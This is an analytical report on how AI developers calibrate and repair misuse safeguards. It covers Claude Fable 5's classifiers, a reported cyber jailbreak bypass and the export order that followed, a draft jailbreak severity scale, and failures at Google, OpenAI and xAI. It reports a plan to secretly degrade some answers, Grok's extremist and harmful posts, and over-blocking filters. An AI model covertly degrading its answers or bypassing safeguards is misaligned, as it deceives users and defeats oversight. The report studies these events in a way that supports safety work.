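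The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces before any other processing, so the model apparently has to meet the 90% requirement without an output filter. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in a similar way, with its classifiers off.

China also sets numerical standards for data filtering, which Western developers describe only vaguely. A company may not use a data source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or harmful. After filtering, people must check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Automated tools must check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable. These checks measure how clean the data is, but they don't show what the finished model knows, since a small share of a huge dataset could still contain plenty of dangerous material.

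The 90% requirement is in the main text, while the two refusal rates appear only in an appendix marked "for reference" and so carry less legal weight. The main text requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but gives no rate. The whole document is formally a recommended standard, as the "T" in GB/T indicates, but it supports the government's registration process. Under a 2024 predecessor, translated in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, companies had to assess their services and submit the results when they registered.

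It is hard to know how strictly officials apply the standard. The Georgetown University research center that published the English translation of the 2025 version doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given fierce competition and rapid model updates in China. The standard requires companies to have a process for reassessing a model after important updates, but companies do the reassessment themselves.

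### Britain's test for age checks

Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't set a general standard for AI models, but it does require one safeguard to be "highly effective". Services that allow pornography, including AI tools that generate it, must use age checks that are highly effective at determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom, the communications regulator, explained in January 2025 what this means. An age check has to meet four criteria:

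- It is technically accurate, so it determines age correctly in test conditions.
- It is robust, so it also works in real conditions, such as poor lighting, and resists simple tricks that children are likely to try.
- It is reliable, so it gives consistent results based on trustworthy evidence.
- It is fair, so it doesn't work much worse for some groups of people, such as those with darker skin.

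Ofcom also names methods that can be highly effective, including matching a face to photo ID, estimating age from a face, and checking with a bank or mobile operator. Asking users to state their age doesn't qualify. A service that uses one of the named methods can still fall short if it sets the method up badly. Services must keep written records of their age checks, and Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

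Ofcom set no minimum accuracy rate because it thought the evidence was too limited to support one. A single rate would also not show how errors depend on the chosen age threshold. Suppose a system's age estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of three years. If it admits anyone who looks at least 18, a 17-year-old has about a 37% chance of getting in. If it admits only people who look at least 25, that chance falls to about 0.4%, but a 22-year-old has an 84% chance of failing and having to prove their age another way.

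The higher threshold is a safety margin like the one around Fable 5's biology filter, and showing ID is the fallback. But age checks are easier to evaluate than misuse filters. Testers can recruit people whose ages they know and count the mistakes, while experts may disagree about whether a biology question is dangerous. A standard for misuse filters would also need to give more weight to mistaken blocks, because a biologist can't easily prove that an experiment is harmless, whereas an adult who fails the face check can prove their age in a minute or two.

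## What happened to the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 after launch?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, while some of its red-teaming was still going on. By September the company had changed the model's safeguards four times, once while a government order kept the model offline.

### A filter that was too broad on purpose

At launch, Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said it had tuned them cautiously to release the model "both safely and quickly". The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model).

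Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It now sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research and because its models had become better at practical scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and did better than models built specifically for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

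Anthropic was also short of time. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. It still launched the model with broad filters because precise ones would have taken longer. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

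Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges that its earlier filter flagged in shadow deployment, because a session can contain many exchanges. If sessions averaged 20 exchanges and the safeguards triggered once in each affected session, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of exchanges, or five times the earlier rate.

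The average also combines programmers who never saw a fallback with biologists who saw one on almost every request. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model when asked "What is protein?" the day after launch, but answered the question normally by the time the article appeared. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

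Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including business customers' data, for 30 days. Some attacks are spread across many requests, so staff can recognize them only by looking back at earlier ones. The company said the records would also help it find false positives.

### The restriction that users couldn't see

Anthropic's apps told users when a classifier blocked a biology or cybersecurity request. But page 13 of the system card also disclosed a restriction that would be "not visible to the user". If a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, for example by building the infrastructure to train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer less useful. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

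Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that a model is "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without notifying him. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

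On June 10, the day after launch, Anthropic gave in and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. Users would see a notice when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and outside developers' software would receive a reason for the refusal.

Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the restriction, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). When a block is visible, users know that a request failed and can keep rewording it until something works. A filter that catches all these variations takes longer to develop and usually blocks a wider range of requests. Attackers learn less from a hidden restriction, so Anthropic could aim it at fewer requests and release it sooner, with what the company called "very few false positives".

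This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because hiding a safeguard also removes one of the main ways to find its mistakes. Users could see that Fable 5 had declined to explain protein, and Anthropic soon fixed the problem. If the model had quietly given a poor explanation instead, most people would have blamed the model rather than the safeguard. With the safeguard hidden, outsiders had no way to check the claim of very few false positives.

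An Anthropic spokesperson warned that making the restriction visible might also mean more false positives for users while the company refined the classifiers. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* proposes a general rule that companies disclose conditional interventions prominently, not in a little-noticed section of a model card. Under the proposal, employees could reasonably blow the whistle on undisclosed interventions.

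### What outside testers could measure

The hidden restriction was a particular problem for people who test models. If a model does badly on a machine learning task, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill or a hidden safeguard interfered.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how visible fallbacks caused a milder version of the same problem. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Testers who connected their own software got a refusal instead, which they could either count as a failure or retry with Opus 4.8.

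Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's overall score but greatly lowered its score on science questions. Vals AI, an independent testing company, gave Fable 5 an overall score of 75.14% with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 93.18% and 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The gap consists of refused questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused more than a third of the test.

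Refusals were also common in practical work. Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Both rates are above the 5% of sessions that Anthropic reported, probably because benchmarks contain far more advanced science than ordinary use.

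The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to do its verified evaluation of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days. Anthropic meant this retention rule to help it study attacks, but the rule reduced the independent evidence about what the model could do.

Scores from a model with classifiers also go out of date when the company adjusts the classifiers. A laboratory choosing a model for biology in August couldn't rely on a score from June, even though Anthropic was still selling the model under the same name.

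### The export control order of June 12

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within days of its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and then discussed it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

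Anthropic and the administration give different accounts of June 12. An official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's response to the problem, while a source close to Anthropic said it had never refused to fix anything.

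The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

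The government was concerned because a user who got past all of Fable 5's filters would have the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. If that was right, they had found something close to a universal jailbreak, which no tester had found before launch.

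### How much the bypass unlocked

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

By June 30 Anthropic had tested this comparison more thoroughly and found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic named could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

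This is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report wasn't very dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique. Testing the technique on vulnerabilities that ordinary models can find doesn't show whether it would help with those that only Mythos 5 can find. To learn that, testers would have to try it on tasks that Mythos 5 completes and weaker models don't. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" but didn't describe a test of this kind.

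Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, said the researchers had obtained the kind of help defenders need every day to find and fix bugs. More than 100 security leaders asked the government to lift the order, according to SC Media. Their letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good".

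The letter's second point goes further than Anthropic would. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 because it considered the model better at hacking than any other model, and on June 30 it still wrote that only the most skilled human experts could match it. The bypass mattered little if the signatories are right that the model behind the filters was no special threat. But if Anthropic is right, the filters matter a great deal, and the government had reason to take a reported bypass seriously even if this one turned out to be minor.

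Part of the disagreement comes from the safety margin, which Anthropic had made much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than for any earlier model. Getting an answer to a request inside the margin bypasses a safeguard but may not provide anything harmful. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding a bypass of this kind. A wider margin makes serious misses less likely, but it also gives researchers more harmless jailbreaks to report.

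Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would be true if the rule covered every model, since every current safeguard has some weakness. But an administration official told Axios that the concern applied only to models at the level of Mythos or above. A rule limited to those models would have stopped only the most capable releases.

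The bypass probably wasn't the only reason for the order. Besides the 111 organizations the administration had approved, Anthropic had given about 50 others access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that this damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks some export limits on AI may be justified, questioned whether objective security concerns drove the decision. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't written the export laws for publicly accessible AI systems.

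Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the process in this case. The letter didn't specify the security concern, and by June 12 Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

### What Anthropic did before the order was lifted

During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but the government eventually accepted a much weaker standard. Many security experts say that no known method can make safeguards impossible to bypass.

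On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). For the moment, the government was relying more on who the users were than on how strong the filters were. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

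By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which would mean a failure rate of 0.1%, while Anthropic's wording allows for nearly 1%.

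Either figure describes one technique, which the developers already knew when they trained the classifier. Testing the classifier on that technique shows that the repair worked, but not how the classifier would handle a different bypass or even a substantial variation on this one. Anthropic didn't publish how many cases it tried.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic's account of their verdict is public. Earlier in June, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

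If Anthropic reported the verdict accurately, the order is puzzling, because the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department restricted the model. Officials may not have had that assessment on June 12, or they may have cared more about how Anthropic had responded to the warning than about the filters' overall strength.

Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. It had also described the behavior it was now blocking as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Programmers and defenders therefore got more false alarms from a safeguard against something Anthropic didn't consider dangerous. But they also got the model back, which might have taken much longer without the new classifier.

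Anthropic made several promises as well:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks to the government and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
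- It will work toward a shared, voluntary standard for all leading developers.

The first promise builds on an existing practice. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the government before launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials knew the release date and didn't object. More time with the safeguards could let government testers find a bypass before the public does. But the published promises include neither a deadline for the government's answer nor a test result that would clear a model, so another developer couldn't use them to predict whether its own release would lead to an order.

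Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, though no law required such approval for a new model. The voluntary arrangements in the June executive order hadn't prevented the crisis. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, called the episode an example of the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the possibility of another shutdown could complicate Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

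### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that companies and governments needed a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Anthropic first sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups to clarify what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits. They may also block many low-risk dual uses as part of the safety margin, but they aren't meant to block harmless work such as debugging.

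Finding vulnerabilities is hard to place in any one of these groups. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not those that only top experts could. A classifier often can't distinguish the two kinds based on the request, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

The draft scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
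|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, offer the same help | Greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | Already public |

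The scores add up to a provisional level from 0, "Informational", to 4, "Critical". Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe and widespread software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have had a high capability gain, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

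Amazon's finding would also score zero by Anthropic's account, since weaker models could do everything in the report. It would score very high by the account in Fox Business, because it unlocked abilities that no other public model had. The scale would have shown both sides what to test, though it wouldn't have settled the dispute. They could have tried the technique on harder vulnerabilities and compared the results with other models' results.

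The first criterion has the same weakness as labs' arguments about marginal risk, because a jailbreak scores lower as other models catch up, even if the total danger is growing. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding which one to fix first, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the whole industry's safeguards are good enough.

Because the scores are added, a milder jailbreak that everybody knows about could also score as high as one that gives a single capable group expert-level help. The more serious jailbreak may get few points for discoverability because the group keeps it secret. The power to raise a level partly solves this, but the result then depends on whoever makes that judgment.

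While Fable 5 was still offline, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had proposed a different scale in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). It also has four criteria, three of which roughly match Anthropic's: how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how easily others can obtain or reproduce the method. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a longer conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. Depth would have helped describe the AI Security Institute's results on Fable 5, which were very different for single answers and long tasks.

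CNAS also recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, and match the government's response to the risk. In June, the most detailed public comparison with other models came from the company whose product was under restriction. A government process could have produced an independent comparison, but it would also need to be fast, since Fable 5 was offline little more than a day after Jassy's call.

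For the most severe class of jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also set up a program for outsiders to submit jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. By September it was apparently using the scale's terms, writing in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That doesn't rule out its having found some at the next level down, "High", which is several times less serious on the scale but still well above a minor bypass.

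### The August change to the biology filter

On August 7 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier that had blocked almost everything at launch. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 handed about 85% fewer biology-related requests to another model than before, so it could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology, and give doctors more support. It still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which now went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

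For misses, Anthropic gave no figure, only its assurance that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

An 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier lets through more dangerous requests. Suppose the old classifier sent 100,000 biology requests a week to the weaker model and the new one sends 15,000, so Fable 5 now answers another 85,000. If all of them are questions about blood tests and homework, the new classifier is better. But if 85 of them are serious attempts to get help with a weapon, it lets through 85 dangerous requests a week that the old one caught, even though 99.9% of the newly allowed requests are harmless.

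Anthropic could have distinguished the two cases by running both classifiers on the same set of harmful requests, including jailbreak attempts, and publishing the share that each one caught. It may well have run this comparison internally, since the developers must have tested something to conclude that the classifier still generally triggers. Secrecy isn't a convincing reason to withhold these percentages, because they wouldn't show attackers which requests get through. OpenAI published a similar figure, the share of difficult biology cases that GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught.

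The missing figure matters more here than it would for a weaker model. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't find anywhere else, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Users would have noticed the reduction in fallbacks without an announcement, but they can't observe the misses, so they have to rely on Anthropic's assurance.

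### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

In September Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. It said medical and biology questions would lead to 85% fewer interventions, and some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. The biology figure is probably the August improvement carried over to the new model, since a second 85% cut would leave only about 2% of the original fallbacks.

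The 60% reduction is harder to interpret because it depends on which version of Fable 5 Anthropic used as the baseline. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter became less precise on June 30, when Anthropic added the classifier for Amazon's technique. If the company compared Fable 5.1 with the August version of Fable 5, some of the reduction may have just reversed the effect of the June 30 change. Anthropic made a clearer comparison in the system card, where it wrote that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

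Anthropic also chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. A wider margin normally blocks more harmless requests, so the claim of fewer false positives needs explaining. The classifier may have become more accurate, which would let Anthropic block a wider range of borderline requests while making fewer mistakes elsewhere. The definition of false positives may also explain the claim. The system card describes them as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Read literally, this excludes harmless requests inside the safety margin, which Anthropic blocks on purpose. Those blocks still affect users, so the number of interventions per session is a better measure of the burden on them.

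In the same release, Anthropic introduced safeguards for business customers that it said could protect their data as effectively as keeping none of it, while still letting Anthropic look for misuse. This answered one of the main complaints about the 30-day rule.

Some customers had already looked for alternatives. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Mistaken blocks therefore cost Anthropic business, which gave it a reason to keep narrowing the filters.

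On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as two versions of one underlying model. It kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, the public version. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, whereas in June Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to partners already in its program.

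## What do other rollbacks and repairs show?

Few safeguards have as detailed a public history as Fable 5's. Google, OpenAI and xAI have published less about their repairs, so part of the record comes from users' logs and press reports. Five cases are documented well enough to compare. A safeguard got in the way of ordinary use in three of them, and the product had too few safeguards in the other two, both at xAI.

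### Gemini's images of people

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) explains that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't always produce players of one ethnicity.

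Within three weeks, Gemini's pictures were spreading online because they were historically inaccurate, often playing down or leaving out white people. Google paused the generation of images of people on February 22, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, identified two faults. Google had tuned the model for variety without accounting for requests where variety was wrong, such as a picture of people in a particular historical setting. Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests entirely.

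Google could have found the first fault with a fairly simple test. Testers could have paired each open request, such as a veterinarian with a dog, with a specific one, such as a white veterinarian with a dog, and checked that Gemini varied the people only for the open request. Tests of refusals can similarly use both harmful and harmless requests. Raghavan describes what Google tuned for but gives no test results from before the launch, so readers can't tell whether the company skipped such a test or ran one and misjudged the results. If the model really did grow more cautious after launch, the second fault would have been harder to catch beforehand, and Google would have needed to repeat its tests while people were using the feature.

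Google began to bring back images of people on August 28, 2024, about six months after the pause, as Axios reported that day in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Gemini now used a newer image model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* says the company had also improved its evaluation sets, carried out red-teaming and written clear product principles. Paying customers got early access, starting in English. Google still didn't allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

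Raghavan had promised "extensive testing" before the return, and Google's list suggests that the company did it. But the announcement gave no error rate for either fault, so outsiders couldn't check how much better the new version was.

Google took six months to fix a feature that had existed for only three weeks. It could probably have removed the tuning for variety much sooner, but then Gemini might have gone back to showing one type of person by default. Google needed a model that could distinguish open requests from specific ones, and until it had one, it could safely leave the feature off because nobody depended heavily on it.

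### Codex users sent to an older model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity at launch. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but couldn't rule it out. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 for the same reason.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes some of the safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and it used classifiers to look for suspicious activity. Users who did high-risk security work could apply for trusted access. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers", so in effect it planned to finish adjusting the classifiers while paying customers used the model.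 It gave no false positive rate.

A week later, a customer on an expensive Codex plan noticed that the model was much slower and felt different than it had that morning. The customer turned on detailed logs and found that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering (*Ask HN*, 2026). Codex had given no notice of the switch. A commenter later reported in the thread that the rerouting had come back even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

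This was a fallback like Fable 5's for biology, but without a notice. As with Fable 5's hidden restriction, most users couldn't report mistakes they didn't know about.

It is hard to tell how quickly OpenAI fixed the problem. A commenter on a Hacker News post by usefulposter wrote that a bug had made OpenAI wrongly flag some users and that the company appeared to have fixed it. This is weak evidence, and it seems to conflict with the report that rerouting had returned. A bug would be a different failure from an overcautious threshold, because OpenAI could fix it without accepting more misses.

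OpenAI also planned to tell people when it rerouted them. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's plan to add notices to every version of Codex, with a link for verifying identity. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI was telling users when a request needed additional safety checks, and switching to a weaker model had become a choice they could see.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). These safeguards were meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". This complaint and the programmers' complaint about too many safeguards could both be justified,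 because a classifier that detects malicious users does little to stop a model from misbehaving on its own.

### ChatGPT's guesses about age

OpenAI began rolling out another safeguard on January 20, 2026. A model estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, limits material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the model uses how long an account has existed, when it is usually active, how its use changes over time, and the owner's stated age. If OpenAI isn't confident about a person's age, it applies the teen version.

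OpenAI gave no error rate in this announcement. It wrote that deployment would help it learn which signals improve accuracy, so the rollout was partly a test. OpenAI could have measured much of this beforehand in shadow deployment, by comparing the model's guesses with the real ages of users who had already proved their age, though it may have done so privately.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the feature soon put some adults in the teen version. They can appeal by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of verification and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. Users who verify their age in advance avoid the predictions. Some adults told to prove their age still objected to the loss of privacy.

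The appeal also matters because an account can change category later. According to OpenAI's help page, an updated prediction can move someone from the adult version to the teen one, so an adult who was classified correctly in January could be misclassified in June.

This resembles a two-stage misuse filter, except that users have to start the second stage themselves and submit a photo of their face. Some adults will decide that the full version isn't worth doing this, and their accounts will stay wrongly labeled.

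Teenagers whom the model mistakes for adults are unlikely to start the second stage. Suppose ChatGPT had 100 million accounts, 10 million of them belonging to minors, and the model caught 90% of the minors while wrongly flagging 5% of the adults. Of the 13.5 million accounts placed in the teen version, 4.5 million, or a third, would belong to adults with a reason to complain. Another 1 million accounts would belong to minors with unrestricted access, who would have no reason to report the mistake. These numbers are invented, but adults would make most of the complaints at almost any error rate. OpenAI can therefore use appeals to find and correct wrongly flagged adults, but it needs a separate study to find the minors the model missed.

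### Grok's instructions in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions in public on the social network X, which xAI owns. On July 4, 2025, Elon Musk, who runs both, announced that Grok had improved significantly. Four days later it praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and described how to break into a user's home.

xAI's account of the cause appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the software around the model accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI's staff ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible, including ablations, in which they removed parts of the instructions to see what changed. They blamed a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and others telling it to match the tone of the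 post it was answering. When Grok answered an extremist post, it imitated the extremism.

The faulty instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok on X. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that xAI first responded publicly on the evening of July 8, saying it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts and crediting X's users with helping it find problems. By the weekend Grok was posting on X again. xAI said it had deleted the old instructions, restructured the system, and tested it with simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered the bad answers.

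Others doubted that the accident was the whole explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the repaired version kept a similar line but required empirical evidence for such claims. If Grok behaved better with that line in place, the line probably wasn't enough to cause the outburst by itself. It could still have made the effect of the old instructions worse, and xAI published too little about its experiments for outsiders to rule this out.

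In a letter to members of Congress, obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs called the incident "a bug, plain and simple" and said the company carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update. She also wrote that the underlying model had not changed. Both statements may be true, but the process still had a gap. Tests of the model would not have found the fault, because it was in text that other software attached to each request. A rule that staff must test every update also doesn't cover a change that nobody meant to make. xAI would have needed an automatic check that compared the full prompt Grok received with the approved one, or a monitor that could stop Grok from posting.

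xAI promised additional testing before releases. It had announced its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after the posts. A group of senators complained that xAI launched it without any documentation of safety testing, according to Senator Hickenlooper's office. The company thus repaired the old product and released a new one in the same week, and published evidence mainly about the repair.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

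xAI had another failure within six months. In early January 2026, X users were asking Grok to edit photos of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Researchers found that it was producing thousands of such images an hour without the subjects' consent, as Nolan (2026) reports.

Users did most of this by simply asking, without a jailbreak. A small red-team exercise would almost certainly have found the problem, because requests to undress people are among the most predictable misuses of an image editor. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that apps made for this purpose had existed since around 2019.

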